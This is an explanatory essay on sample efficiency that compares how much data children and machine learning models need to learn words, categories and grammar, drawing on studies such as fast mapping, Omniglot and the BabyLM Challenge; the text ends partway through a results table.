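# How much data people and machines need to learn, and what a human-like world model would cost to train

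## What sample efficiency is and how it is measured

Sample efficiency measures how little data a learner needs to reach a specified level of performance on a task. The learner may be a person, an animal or a computer program. The term comes from machine learning, the branch of computer science concerned with programs that improve with experience.

Sample efficiency comes up most often in comparisons between people and artificial neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that training sets from data. By most counts, people need far less data. *On the Robustness of Modeling Grounded Word Learning* contrasts children, who learn to talk from millions of words, with language models (networks that learn to predict text), which take in billions or trillions. A teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice, according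 to the essay *The data black hole at the center of AI*, while self-driving systems need vastly more. Researchers disagree about why. The brain may use a learning algorithm that nobody has found yet, or people may know more when they start or have bigger networks in their heads. The answer also affects what it would cost to give a machine an understanding of the world as rich as a person's. But some of the disagreement is about how to count the data, which has to be settled first.

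### Why the ratio depends on the score

A learning curve shows how a learner's score rises with the amount of data. Suppose two learners practise naming birds from photographs, and their (invented) curves pass through these points:

| Score | Learner A needs | Learner B needs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 photographs | 20 photographs | 2 |
| 80% | 50 photographs | 500 photographs | 10 |
| 90% | 200 photographs | 20,000 photographs | 100 |
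| 95% | 1,000 photographs | never gets there | none |

A is two, ten or a hundred times as sample-efficient, depending on the performance level used for the comparison, and at 95% there is no ratio.

Real curves show the same pattern. *HuMam* (2025) compares two controllers for a humanoid robot, both trained by reinforcement learning, which means they learn from rewards for their actions. To reach a total reward of 240, the new controller needed 15.8 million samples and the older one 18.2 million, so the new one needed 13% fewer. To reach 260, it needed 42% fewer, 20.2 million against 35.0 million. The older controller peaked at about 270, so no ratio can be calculated for a target of 280. This is why Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, insists that learners be compared at a fixed threshold of skill that all of them can reach.

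Even with the threshold fixed, the same result can be reported as different numbers. A method that needs half the samples uses 50% fewer, but it is 100% more sample-efficient by the formula in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026). When two methods reach different scores with the same amount of data, researchers need an indirect measure. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, Kotha and Liang (2026) first run a reference method on several amounts of data and fit a curve to its loss (its prediction error). From the curve, they estimate D(L), the amount of data the reference method would need to reach loss L. If one method ends at loss L₁ and a better one at L₂, the gain in data efficiency is D(L₂)/D(L₁). A gain of 2 means that the worse method would need about twice the data to match the better one.

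"Data efficiency" in this sense means the same thing as sample efficiency, though usage is not settled. *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) uses the phrase for a property of a task, namely how much performance on it would still improve with more training examples.

### Units that do not convert

Researchers measure data in units that suit the task. They usually count examples for object recognition, and words or tokens for language. A token is a piece of text, either a word or part of one, that a language model processes. Researchers measure driving and video data in hours, and sensory input in bytes. In reinforcement learning, the unit is the environment step, which is one action together with its result.

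We can infer little about the gap in one of these units from the gap in another. If a person masters a video game in 2 hours and a program takes 200, the program needs 100 times as many hours. If the program acts 15 times a second and the person about once a second, the program needs about 1,500 times as many actions. And if the person's eyes deliver 100 times as many bytes per second as the small picture the program receives, both learners need the same number of bytes.

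A unit of data also doesn't always mean the same thing for a model as for a child. *Artificial Neural Network Language Models Predict Human Brain Responses to Language* warns that what a single token does for a model depends on the model's architecture and training set-up, which makes it hard to compare a model's token count with a child's. Chollet proposes a cleaner measure of experience that counts only information that is both relevant to the task and new to the learner, so a thousandth near-identical video frame adds almost nothing. But his definition depends on the length of the shortest program that solves the task, which no general procedure can compute, so in practice researchers use hours and tokens.

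### What the learner knew beforehand

A prior is what a learner assumes or knows before it sees the data in question. It may be inherited, built in or learned earlier.

Suppose a learner asks yes/no questions to find out which of 1,000 equally likely rules governs a game. A well-chosen question eliminates half of the remaining rules, so about 10 answers are enough, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. A second learner already knows that the rule is one of four and needs only 2 answers. It looks five times as sample-efficient, even though both learners follow the same procedure.

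Here the data needed is the base-2 logarithm of the number of candidates, which is the number of bits it takes to label each one. *A Brief Introduction to Machine Learning for Engineers* (2017) shows that when examples arrive at random instead of through chosen questions, the number that guarantees a good choice also grows with this logarithm. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) explains that this is because some wrong candidates will fit the examples by chance when the list of candidates is too long.

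A prior can also weight some candidates more heavily than others without ruling any out. If the first learner gives one rule a probability of one half and asks about it first, it needs about 6 questions on average. This reduction depends on the weighting being right, because the learner needs 11 questions whenever that rule is wrong. The learner with only four candidates faces a worse risk, because no amount of data will help if the true rule is not among them.

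*Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (Nguyen, Jiang and Kong, 2026) measures the value of prior knowledge in examples. A learner must recover d hidden weights from noisy examples, and a description of the task indicates roughly where the weights lie. The description has precision c, which is 1 divided by the square of its typical error. A learner with only the description has a prediction error of d/c. A learner that starts with almost no idea of the weights and sees t examples has an error of d/(t − d − 1). The two errors are equal when t = c + d + 1, so with five weights and a precision of 100, the description is worth about 106 examples. After the learner has seen 100 examples, the same description is worth 103 more. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the description belongs to some other task, its initial value falls to 4.7 examples, then rises to 83.5 after 100 examples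 have given the learner evidence on whether to trust it. The problem and the learner are idealised, but the result shows that prior knowledge is not worth a fixed number of examples.

Prior training can also reduce the number of examples a neural network needs. Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026), in *Nothing from Something*, taught simple arithmetic without the number zero to two copies of a network the size of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. One copy had started from random parameters. The other had first trained on English text from which the researchers had removed arithmetical symbols and nearly all numerals. Neither copy could do sums containing zero without examples, but the one trained on English needed 48.5% fewer examples to reach the same accuracy on new sums containing zero.

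The second copy is about twice as sample-efficient as its twin if we leave out its English training, which came to about 48 billion tokens (98,000 steps, each of 480 sequences of 1,024 tokens). If we count that training, the copy needed a few hundred fewer sums but took those 48 billion tokens as well. Sample efficiency is therefore undefined until we state the learner's prior.

People also start with some knowledge. Drawing on developmental psychology, Chollet lists inherited expectations about solid objects, agents that pursue goals, small numbers and space. Because measuring such knowledge in full is impractical, he recommends comparing only learners whose priors are reasonably similar. Hardly any comparison between a person and a neural network meets that condition.

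### From scratch, by fine-tuning, or in context

How much a machine knows beforehand depends largely on which of three ways it learns the new thing.

Training from scratch starts with random parameters. The designers' choice of architecture is still a kind of prior, but the model has to learn nearly everything else from the data.

Pretraining is a first, broad stage of training. Fine-tuning then adjusts the network's parameters further for a narrower purpose, and can use far less data. Kotha and Liang's main experiments used 4 million tokens of specialised text, with a total training budget of 4 billion tokens.

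With in-context learning, the user puts instructions or a few worked examples into the model's input, and the model applies the pattern to the next case without any change to its parameters. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) introduced GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model, and tested it this way on every task.

Comparisons with children usually use a model trained from scratch, counting all the words a child has heard against all the text in the model's pretraining. This is defensible for a baby learning its first language, inherited knowledge aside, but not for a teenager learning to drive. The teenager has already spent years seeing, moving and being driven around, so the closer counterpart is a pretrained model that is fine-tuned or given a few examples in context. This choice greatly affects the measured gap between people and machines. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026),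 in *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep*, place pretraining many orders of magnitude behind people in sample efficiency, and in-context learning much closer, though still behind.

*The data black hole at the center of AI* argues that machines still learn less efficiently than people when the comparison is better matched. An educated adult can learn another programming language without a hundred professors, whereas AI companies pay hundreds of experts to produce training material for each new skill, even for models that are already pretrained. This is a good objection because both the adult and the model have prior training, but the essay doesn't provide learning curves for the two that reach the same score.

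### Data, computation and energy

A learner can need little data but a lot of other resources. Chollet distinguishes efficiency with information from efficiency with computation, time and energy. Computation is usually counted in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Energy is separate from computation because the same number of operations uses more energy on one machine than on another.

Computation can stand in for data, up to a point. Lee and colleagues built language models that pause after every 256 tokens and process the latest stretch again, which they call sleep. On unfamiliar computer code, a model with one extra pass needed 2.10 times less preceding text to predict as well as an ordinary model, and a model with three extra passes needed 2.39 times less. Training cost roughly two and four times as much computation, so the second doubling bought far less than the first. (With very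 little text to go on, the sleeping models did slightly worse than the ordinary one. The ranking, too, can depend on where on the curve one looks.)

The exchange of computation for data can go further in pretraining. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Pre-training under infinite compute* that a standard method would need 5.17 times as much text to match what their best method could achieve with 200 million tokens and unlimited computation. The returns also diminish here. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) found this in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* for both repeating and paraphrasing a fixed body of text.

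Repetition is easy to miss in a count of data. The BabyLM Challenge, a contest to train language models on roughly as much text as a child hears, capped the size of the text but let entrants train on it as many times as they liked, as *The Limitations of Large Language Models for Understanding Human Language and Cognition* points out. People may also repeat some of their data. *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness*, a study of how children recognise objects, leaves open whether they get extra use out of what they have seen by reworking it offline, for instance in dreams. If they do, nobody knows how many passes over the data to count for them.

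World models raise the same accounting problem. A world model is an internal model that predicts how a situation will unfold, including after an action. People use one when they move a glass back from the edge of a table without first having to see it fall. A program with a good world model can try out actions inside the model, so it needs fewer real attempts. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning and games, methods without such a model often use a sample once and then discard it, while methods with one can learn from few samples if the model predicts well. If a program takes 1,000 real steps and 100,000 imagined ones, its sample size by the usual count is 1,000, and the imagined steps count only as computation.

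### Four questions for any comparison

A reader should be able to answer four questions before drawing a conclusion from a ratio that compares a person with a machine. The second and third come from Chollet's conditions for a fair comparison.

1. What did the researchers count, and would the gap survive a change of unit?
2. What did each learner know already, and does the count include the data that went into that knowledge?
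3. Did both learners reach the same final skill?
4. How much computation did each spend per example, including repeated passes and imagined practice?

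## Learning a new category from one or a few examples

People can often use a new word correctly after seeing one example. A child who hears an adult call an animal at the zoo a tapir will usually recognise the next tapir. An image classifier that starts from random parameters typically needs far more labelled pictures to do the same. Counting the examples in such tasks is easier than establishing what prior knowledge or built-in biases each learner started with.

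### What children pick up from one encounter

Psychologists call a child's first quick guess at a word's meaning fast mapping. Carey and Bartlett introduced the term in *Acquiring a Single New Word* (1978), a study of how much a three-year-old learns from one casual encounter with a new word. The 19 children were between 3 years and 3 years 10 months old. At nursery school, a teacher took each child aside, pointed out two trays and said something like "Bring me the chromium one. Not the red one, the chromium one." The chromium tray was olive green. A child could bring the right tray without attending to the new word, because "not the red one" was enough to identify it.

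A different adult tested the children seven to ten days later. When asked to find the chromium colour among nine, 8 of the 19 chose olive, as did 6 of 20 children who had never heard the word, presumably because olive looked like the odd one out. The difference was not statistically significant. Asking the children which words were names of colours gave better evidence. Eight understood the question, and four of those accepted "chromium" but rejected "tearval", a nonsense word they had not met before. Ten weeks later the children heard "chromium" twice more, after which only one had learned both the word and its exact colour, and eight had learned nothing.

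The famous result is therefore weaker than its reputation, as Swingley (2010) points out in *Fast Mapping and Slow Mapping in Children's Word Learning*. When later researchers taught words more explicitly, tested sooner and offered fewer choices, children did much better. Heibeck and Markman (1987), in *Word learning in children*, found that even two-year-olds could quickly narrow down the meaning of a new word for a colour, shape or texture. But children rarely retain a fast-mapped word for even five minutes, according to *Why word learning is not fast* (Munro, Baker and colleagues, 2012).

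Fast mapping also seems to depend on some prior knowledge. Carey and Bartlett cite a dissertation by Rice, who taught the word "red" to 11 children of about the same age who knew no colour words. The children needed 85 trials on average. When Rice then tried to teach them to tell "red" from "green", four still failed after 1,000 trials. But among Carey and Bartlett's children, those who knew nine or more colour words did no better with "chromium" than those who knew four or fewer. The slow step may be discovering that words can name colours.

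### Learning which properties matter

A child who has seen one cup has to decide whether "cup" covers things of the same shape, the same colour or the same material. English-speaking children tend to choose shape, a preference known as the shape bias. In the first test of it, described in Scientific American, a researcher called a wooden object a "dax", then brought out other toys and asked which were daxes. Some had the original's shape but a different size, some were made of cloth or sponge, and some matched the original in size and texture but not in shape. *Reproducibility and a Unifying Explanation*, a review by Kucker, Samuelson and colleagues of thirty years of this research, found that children systematically went by shape by about the age of two.

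Children can learn the bias early if somebody teaches it to them. Smith, Jones and colleagues (2002), in *Object Name Learning Provides On-the-Job Training for Attention*, studied 16 children aged 17 months, who were too young to show it. Eight came to the laboratory once a week for seven weeks and played with four pairs of made-up objects. The two objects in a pair had the same name and shape but differed in colour, texture and size.

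In the eighth week, the trained children extended the names they had learned to new objects of the same shape 88% of the time, where guessing would give 33%. In the ninth week, the researchers used new names for objects that the children had never seen. The trained children chose the object of the same shape 70% of the time, against 34% for the eight untrained children. Training on four categories had taught them to extend the names of other objects by shape too.

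The training also affected which words children learned at home. Over eight weeks, parents of the trained children reported an average of 41.4 new object names, against 13.8 in the other group, while the groups did not differ in other kinds of words. A second experiment with 24 children tested whether the attention they received might alone explain this. One group repeated the training, another played with the same objects but never heard their names, and a third learned names for categories defined by colour or texture. Only the first group applied the shape rule to new names, and only that group began learning object names faster.

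Each group had eight children, and Kucker and colleagues concede that the early samples in this field were too small by today's standards. But they also report that other studies found the same benefit from training, and that a child's vocabulary predicts the shape bias better than age does. Both findings fit the idea that children learn the bias from the words they already know.

If children learn the shape bias from the objects around them, its strength should depend on where they grow up. In *The origins of the shape bias*, Jara-Ettinger, Levy and colleagues compared people in the United States with the Tsimane', an indigenous people of the Bolivian Amazon who encounter fewer manufactured goods. American children and adults favoured shape when matching simple objects to an example, but Tsimane' children and adults did not. The Tsimane' avoided objects that had nothing in common with the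 example, which shows that they understood the task. Shape identifies cups and toothbrushes more reliably than it identifies plants, so the Tsimane' may have less reason to learn to favour it. The groups also differ in language and customs, and each person answered only one question, so the experiment cannot show which difference matters.

### The size principle

A child who knows that shape matters must still choose among several possible meanings for a new word. A word used for a Dalmatian could mean "Dalmatian", "dog" or "animal". Hearing it used for more Dalmatians doesn't rule out "dog" or "animal", since every Dalmatian is both, but people still become more confident that it means "Dalmatian".

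*Word Learning as Bayesian Inference* (Xu and Tenenbaum, 2007) explains this with Bayes' rule, which multiplies a meaning's prior probability (how plausible it was before the examples) by its likelihood (how well it predicts them). If a speaker picks examples at random from everything the word covers, each example has probability 1/K under a meaning that covers K things, and n examples have probability (1/K)ⁿ. Every example that fits both a smaller and a larger meaning therefore makes the smaller one more probable relative to the larger, which Xu and Tenenbaum call the size principle.

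In this example, "Dalmatians" covers 10 things, "dogs" 100 and "animals" 1,000. Each additional example of a Dalmatian multiplies the odds of "Dalmatians" over "dogs" by 10, and the odds of "dogs" over "animals" by 10. To get probabilities we also need priors. The table uses invented priors that favour "dogs", as an adult might, because people mostly label things at that middle level.

| Dalmatians seen | "Dalmatians" | "dogs" | "animals" |
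|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% | 16% |
| 1 | 33% | 66% | 1% |
| 2 | 83% | 17% | under 0.1% |
| 3 | 98% | 2% | under 0.1% |

The chance that the word applies to a poodle is the sum of the last two columns, so it falls from 67% after one Dalmatian to 2% after three. If the three examples are a Dalmatian, a terrier and a mutt instead, the word can't mean only Dalmatians, and the odds favor "dogs" over "animals" by 5,000 to 1.

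Xu and Tenenbaum first tested the prediction on 22 adults, who saw one or three pictures with a made-up name and chose further examples from 24 other pictures. The percentages here are averages across animals, vegetables and vehicles. After one example, adults chose 76% of the pictures in the same middle-level category, such as dogs of other breeds. They chose 16% after three near-identical examples and 91% after three varied ones. Children aged three and a half to five showed the same pattern, choosing 40%, 6% and 75%. With these children, the researchers named the single object three times and each of the three objects once. The children heard the word equally often in both conditions, so they must have kept track of distinct examples rather than repetitions.

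Spencer and colleagues later got the opposite result when they showed the examples one after another. In *Still Suspicious*, Lewis and Frank (2018) traced the difference to trial order, using 12 online experiments with 600 adults. The effect was large whether the pictures appeared together or in sequence, but only when people did the one-example trials first. When the three-example trials came first, it vanished or reversed, perhaps because people still had the earlier examples in mind. The theory also assumes that the speaker knows the word and chooses examples from the things it names. In an earlier set of replications, *Understanding the Effect of Social Context on Learning*, Lewis and Frank confirmed that people generalise more narrowly when a knowledgeable teacher supplies the example, though the effect was smaller than in the original study.

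The size principle can't explain generalisation without a prior that excludes nearly all possible sets of objects. Xu and Tenenbaum note that a learner who considered every set equally plausible would always prefer the one containing exactly the examples seen so far, and so would never generalise. Part of that prior may come from experience. Children were much less ready than adults to extend a word from one dog to all dogs, which suggests to Xu and Tenenbaum that adults have learned how speakers usually label things.

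### Omniglot

Dogs and peppers are awkward categories for comparing machines with people, because nobody knows how many of them a person has already seen. Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum reduced this problem in *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (2015) by using unfamiliar handwritten characters. Their dataset, Omniglot, contains 1,623 characters from 50 alphabets, each drawn by 20 people. In the main task, the learner sees one drawing of a new character and has to find the same character among 20 from the same alphabet, all drawn by another person, so a random guess would be wrong 95% of the time.

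Their model, Bayesian Program Learning, represents a character as a small program for drawing it. The program specifies the number of strokes, the simple pen movements that make up each stroke, and where each stroke begins, which can be at the start or end of an earlier stroke, somewhere along it, or separate from earlier strokes. Running the program produces a drawing, with some random variation in the path of the pen and in the size and position of the character. To recognise a character, the model searches for programs that could plausibly have produced the example, then checks how well they account for each of the 20 candidates. The model learned its pen movements, and how often each arrangement occurs, from 30 other alphabets.

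| Learner | Error on the 20-way task |
|---|---|
| Bayesian Program Learning | 3.3% |
| People | 4.5% |
| Network trained to judge whether two images match | 8.0% |
| Standard convolutional network | 13.5% |
| Hierarchical deep model | 34.8% |

The model could also draw new examples of a character. Judges who compared them with people's drawings identified the machine's 52% of the time, barely better than chance.

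The learners in this comparison started with different information. The networks learned from finished images, whereas the program-learning model also had records of how people had moved the pen, and its designers had built in the assumption that characters consist of strokes. The human participants had been reading and writing for years.

*The Omniglot Challenge* (2019), by the same three researchers, reviewed progress on the benchmark. Many groups had reported very low error rates on easier versions, which mixed characters from different alphabets and allowed more training characters. One popular method, the prototypical network, had an error rate of about 4% on such a version and 13.7% on the original. With only five alphabets to learn from, its error rate rose to 30.1%, while that of Bayesian Program Learning rose from 3.3% to 4.2%. Another network, trained with extra altered copies of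 the images, had reached 1.5% on the original task, well below the human rate, so recognition on Omniglot no longer separated people from machines. Researchers had made less progress towards the report's larger aim, a single model that could also draw new examples, divide a character into strokes and invent characters in the style of an alphabet.

### Averaging a few images

A neural network can do without a drawing program if it has already learned a good way to describe images. In *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning* (2022), Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky tested networks that had learned to classify about 1.2 million photographs into 1,000 categories on categories outside that set. Such a network converts each image into a long list of numbers, its representation. To learn a new category, one averages the representations of a few examples into a prototype,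 without changing the network's parameters. A new image is then assigned to the category with the nearest prototype.

With five examples of each of two new categories, this rule sorted well over 90% of new images correctly. Averaging helps because each photograph has accidental features, such as its lighting or background, that move its representation away from the category's centre. Averaging m independent examples divides the typical squared distance from the centre by m, so five photographs leave a fifth of the squared error that one does. One or a few examples are enough when the centres of the categories are far apart compared with the remaining error. The spread of the images matters less when it runs in many directions, because little of it then lies along the line between the two centres.

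Pretraining arranges the representations this way, so a full count of the data includes the 1.2 million photographs used for it as well as the five examples.

### Teaching people and language models the same facts

Few studies give people and pretrained models identical new material. Han and McClelland did so in *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don't* (2025), using an invented ranking of five famous Americans by chess skill. Suppose the order is Lincoln, Einstein, Kennedy, Presley, Roosevelt. Learners judged eight true-or-false statements, all about neighbours in the ranking, and were told after each answer whether it was right. Each pair of names always appeared in the same order. The test then covered every pair in both orders, so learners had to reverse what they had learned (if Lincoln is better than Einstein, Einstein is worse than Lincoln) and combine facts (if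 Lincoln is better than Einstein and Einstein is better than Kennedy, Lincoln is better than Kennedy).

The 72 human participants went through the statements 20 times. Han and McClelland fine-tuned three language models of around 70 billion parameters, two from the Llama family and one from DeepSeek, for 75 passes through the same statements. In a separate experiment, the models learned the statements in context.

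In-context learning passed 90% accuracy on the eight statements within two repetitions. People needed ten on average, and fine-tuning 35. The last figure depends on the training settings, so not much hangs on people being 3.5 times as sample-efficient as fine-tuning here. The test results are more telling. People answered 90% of the test items correctly when the ranking placed Einstein above Presley, as most would expect, and 86% when it placed Presley higher. The fine-tuned models managed 79% and 73%. They remembered the original statements perfectly but were at chance on the reversed ones. (The human scores leave out 18 people who had not learned the statements well enough, whereas every fine-tuning run had.)

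In-context learning did better than fine-tuning on the test but worse than people, even when the models could reason in writing before they answered. It was also more sensitive to whether the ranking matched expectations.

Many of the successful people had turned the separate statements into a single ordered list, without anyone suggesting it. Of the 54 people in the analysis, 29 reported having such a list in mind while learning and 37 while taking the test. Those who used one during the test scored about 10 percentage points higher than the rest and took about as long over a distant pair as over a familiar one. Others seem to have recalled individual statements and combined them when asked, which slowed them down. People reported all this afterwards, and better learners may simply find it easier to form a list. But when Han and McClelland gave one of the Llama models the ranking as a single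 line of text, it too answered almost perfectly.

The two machine methods differ because fine-tuning makes the right answer more probable after a particular wording, but does not require the network to work out what else follows. When the statements are in context, the model can apply reasoning skills from pretraining to all of them as it answers, but the knowledge disappears with the input. Lampinen and colleagues, in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025), combined the two methods by having a model draw inferences from new facts in context and adding those inferences to the fine-tuning data. This process, which resembles what the list-makers did in their heads, improved generalisation.

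Han and McClelland's models are also at least two years older than current ones, which reason at much greater length before they answer. A current model might well write out the ranking unprompted. The weakness of plain fine-tuning comes from the training method as much as from the model, so a newer model would not necessarily fix it.

### Who paid for the first lesson?

Learning from one example may take little data only because earlier learning took a lot. In Rice's study, children without that earlier learning took 85 trials to learn a colour word. Without pretraining on the 1.2 million photographs, the image networks would have had no useful representations to average.

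However, the earlier learning does not always require much data. Smith and colleagues trained toddlers for 20 minutes a week for seven weeks, or 140 minutes, during which the toddlers heard at least 560 namings of eight objects. They learned a rule that they could apply to any new object name, though they had already spent 17 months looking at and handling things. Bayesian Program Learning did almost as well with five alphabets as with 30, but its designers supplied knowledge that the model would otherwise have had to learn from data. Evolution may have done something similar for children. Jacob Andreas, a computer scientist quoted by MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences (2025), argues that it prepared infants through general problems of reasoning and learning that had little to do with language. This is an opinion rather than a measurement, but if he is right, a count of the child's own experience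 leaves out part of what the child's learning required.

Extensive earlier learning isn't enough either. Han and McClelland's models had been trained on far more text than any person could read, and after fine-tuning they still could not reverse a sentence about chess. People did better partly because of what they did with the new examples, so earlier learning is not the only reason people can learn from so few.

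The amount of earlier data behind each new category depends on how many categories are learned later. If 1.2 million photographs support learning 1,000 new categories, that is 1,200 photographs per category, which makes the five extra images seem trivial. The figure falls to little more than one photograph per category if the number of new categories rises to a million. Children can also spread their earlier learning over many categories. A grant summary on Grantome gives their vocabulary as roughly 15,000 words after the first several years of language learning.

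## Learning grammar from a hundred million words

Children learn how words combine as well as what they mean. Researchers can compare children and machines more easily on grammar than on pictures, because children hear words and language models read them, so the input to both can be counted in nearly the same unit.

### Words heard and words read

Estimates of what children hear come mostly from recordings. In one large American project, children under four wore a small recorder all day, and software estimated how many words adults spoke nearby, whether to the child or to somebody else. *Increasing The Performance of Cognitively Inspired Data-Efficient Language Models* (2023) draws on this project for a range of 2 to 7 million words a year. At those rates, a child has heard between 26 million and about 90 million words by the age of 13. Researchers usually round the upper figure to 100 million.

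Families differ even more than this range suggests. *Growing Up in a Digital World*, a study of two-year-olds in 84 families, found between 4,228 and 34,418 adult words a day, with a mean of 17,267. That is 1.5 million to 12.6 million words a year, with a mean of 6.3 million. Estimates also depend on the assumed rate of speech and hours of attention. *Cross-situational learning of large lexicons with finite memory* (2018) estimates 32 million words over 18 years if a child hears 600 words an hour and attends for 8 hours a day, but 142 million at 1,800 words an hour and 12 hours a day.

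Cultures also differ in how much adults talk directly to children. Tsimane' adults in Bolivia, for example, say very little directly to their children. Children reliably learn their native language despite these differences.

Children also do so long before they have heard 100 million words. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates that a child has heard 6 to 60 million words by the age of five. It uses a range of 10 to 50 million for ages three to five, when children master most of the grammar that linguists have tested.

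*BabyBabelLM* (Jumelet, Fourtassi and colleagues, 2025) reports that current language models train on more than 10 trillion words. That is 100,000 times what a 13-year-old has heard, and between 200,000 and a million times what a young child needs to speak grammatically. But models also learn law, chemistry, programming and dozens of languages from that text, so these ratios don't show how much text grammar alone requires. To find that out, researchers have to train models on as little text as a child hears.

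### The poverty of the stimulus

Such models also bear on an old argument about whether people are born with some knowledge of grammar. To turn "The dog that is barking is hungry" into a question, an English speaker moves the second "is" to the front: "Is the dog that is barking hungry?" Moving the first one gives "Is the dog that barking is hungry?", which is wrong. The correct rule is to move the verb of the main clause, however many words come before it. A child might instead adopt the rule "move the first 'is'", which gives the right answer for "The dog is hungry" and for nearly every other question the child hears.

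The linguist Noam Chomsky argued in 1965 that children must have innate constraints that steer them to the right rule. This is the argument from the poverty of the stimulus, which Yang and colleagues set out in five steps:

1. A learner has to find the correct rule among many candidates.
2. What the learner hears is limited, noisy and ambiguous, and leaves most of the wrong candidates standing.
3. Children reliably find the correct rule anyway.
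4. It is hard to see how a general-purpose learning method could do this.
5. Children must therefore have built-in biases that are specific to language.

In other words, the argument concludes from the small amount of useful data that the child must have a strong prior.

The second step depends partly on how many sentences children hear that could distinguish between the two question rules. By one estimate, such sentences make up less than 0.1% of speech to children. If an utterance averages five words, 10 million words contain 2 million utterances, and 0.1% of those is 2,000. Whether 2,000 examples are too few depends on the learner.

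Researchers can test the fourth step with language models. Their architecture gives them general biases, but nobody builds rules of grammar into them. If such a model learned the correct rules from only as many words as a child hears, general-purpose learning would be enough in principle, even if children rely on something else. A failure would prove less, since a different model might succeed. Success after trillions of words doesn't rebut the argument, because no child hears that many.

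### The BabyLM Challenge

The BabyLM Challenge has run this kind of test every year since 2023. Entrants train a model on at most 100 million words in its Strict track and at most 10 million in its Strict-Small track. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) added a third track for models that learn English, Dutch and Chinese from 100 million words in total. The organisers supply a collection of text, but entrants may use their own instead. More than a quarter of the organisers' collection is transcripts of conversations with children, and most of the rest is children's books, film subtitles and a simplified version of Wikipedia.

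Since 2025, a model may go through its text only about ten times, so a Strict entry processes up to a billion words. The organisers introduced the limit after *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reported a strong correlation between computation and score. They wanted teams with modest resources to have a chance, and thought it implausible that a child relives every sentence hundreds of times. Even ten passes may be too many, since a child hears each sentence once, as Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) point out in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs*.

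The main test of grammar, BLiMP, consists of 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "Mary likes her bike" and "Mary like her bike". A model scores a point when it gives the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. For comparison, 20 paid adults judged 335 pairs each. A single person agreed with the expected answer about 90% of the time, and the group's combined judgement agreed 96% of the time.

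The test is lenient in one respect, because it scores the model only on its comparison of a correct sentence with an incorrect one. People can tell that "Mary like her bike" is wrong without seeing the correct version.

### Two exercises for one network

GPT-BERT, the winner in 2024, trains a single network on two tasks. The network learns to predict each word from the words before it, as GPT models do, and to fill in hidden words using the words on both sides, as BERT models do. In the sentence "The keys to the old cabinet are missing", the first task includes predicting the word after "cabinet". The second might involve recovering "keys", with "are" as a clue that the missing word is plural.

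A GPT-type network normally predicts a word at the position just before it, while a BERT-type network predicts a hidden word at that word's own position. GPT-BERT moves the BERT-type prediction one position earlier, so both exercises have the same format and the same parameters can learn from both.

In *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of GPT-BERT in which filling in hidden words made up about 6%, 50% or 94% of the training. With 100 million words of training data and fill-in-style testing, these versions scored 62.0, 62.7 and 63.0 on a set of language tasks, so the exact mix hardly mattered. GPT-2, trained only to predict the next word, scored 55.4. Filling in hidden words may not account for the whole gain, because GPT-BERT's architecture also differs from GPT-2's.

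### How close the models come

Bazin and colleagues gathered BLiMP scores from several years of this work.

| Model | 10 million words | 100 million words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| MiniBERTa, trained on Wikipedia | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| ELC-BERT, 2023 winner | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| GPT-BERT, 2024 winner | 0.81 | 0.86 |

The paper's appendix lists a score of 0.71 for GPT-BERT at 10 million words, while its discussion gives 0.81. The best model scores within a few points of an individual person, but it was trained on 100 million words, about twice as many as children have heard by age five. Several studies find that children that age process sentences much as adults do.

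The learning method matters at least as much as the amount of text. ELC-BERT did better with 10 million words than GPT-2 did with 100 million, although entrants in 2023 could train on the same text any number of times. Much larger training sets add surprisingly little on BLiMP. In 2025, Charpentier and colleagues found that some models trained on 100 million words were comparable to a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. The smaller models remained well behind on tasks that require understanding a passage. They also don't learn reliably from examples in their input, an ability that seems to need between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. Much of the extra data in the 100,000-fold gap therefore contributes to things other than basic grammar.

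A third of the training text for GPT-BERT's winning entry came from Cosmopedia, a collection generated by a larger language model. The 100-million-word limit does not count the larger model's own training text.

BLiMP mostly covers constructions that turn up in any large body of text. The poverty-of-the-stimulus argument concerns rarer ones, for which Yang and colleagues built a separate test, PoSH-BENCH. Its minimal pairs cover four rules:

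- **Questions:** which verb moves to the front, as in the example of the barking dog.
- **Reflexives:** in "The boy said the girl likes herself", the last word cannot be "himself".
- **Islands:** some parts of a sentence are closed to question words, which rules out "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?"
- **"Wanna":** people can say "When do you wanna laugh?" but not "Who do you wanna laugh?"

Yang and colleagues tested whether models need direct examples by removing from the training text the sentences that follow the correct rule and contradict the alternative. They also trained a much cruder model, which only counts sequences of up to five words and cannot represent sentence structure. Both models in the table had the filtered text at 10 million words, but the 100-million-word text was unfiltered.

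| Rule | GPT-2, 10 million words | GPT-2, 100 million words | Five-word counter, 10 million words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 56% | 52% | 61% |
| Reflexives | 53% | 73% | 45% |
| Islands | 68% | 82% | 58% |
| "Wanna" | 78% | 92% | 77% |
| Average | 64% | 75% | 60% |

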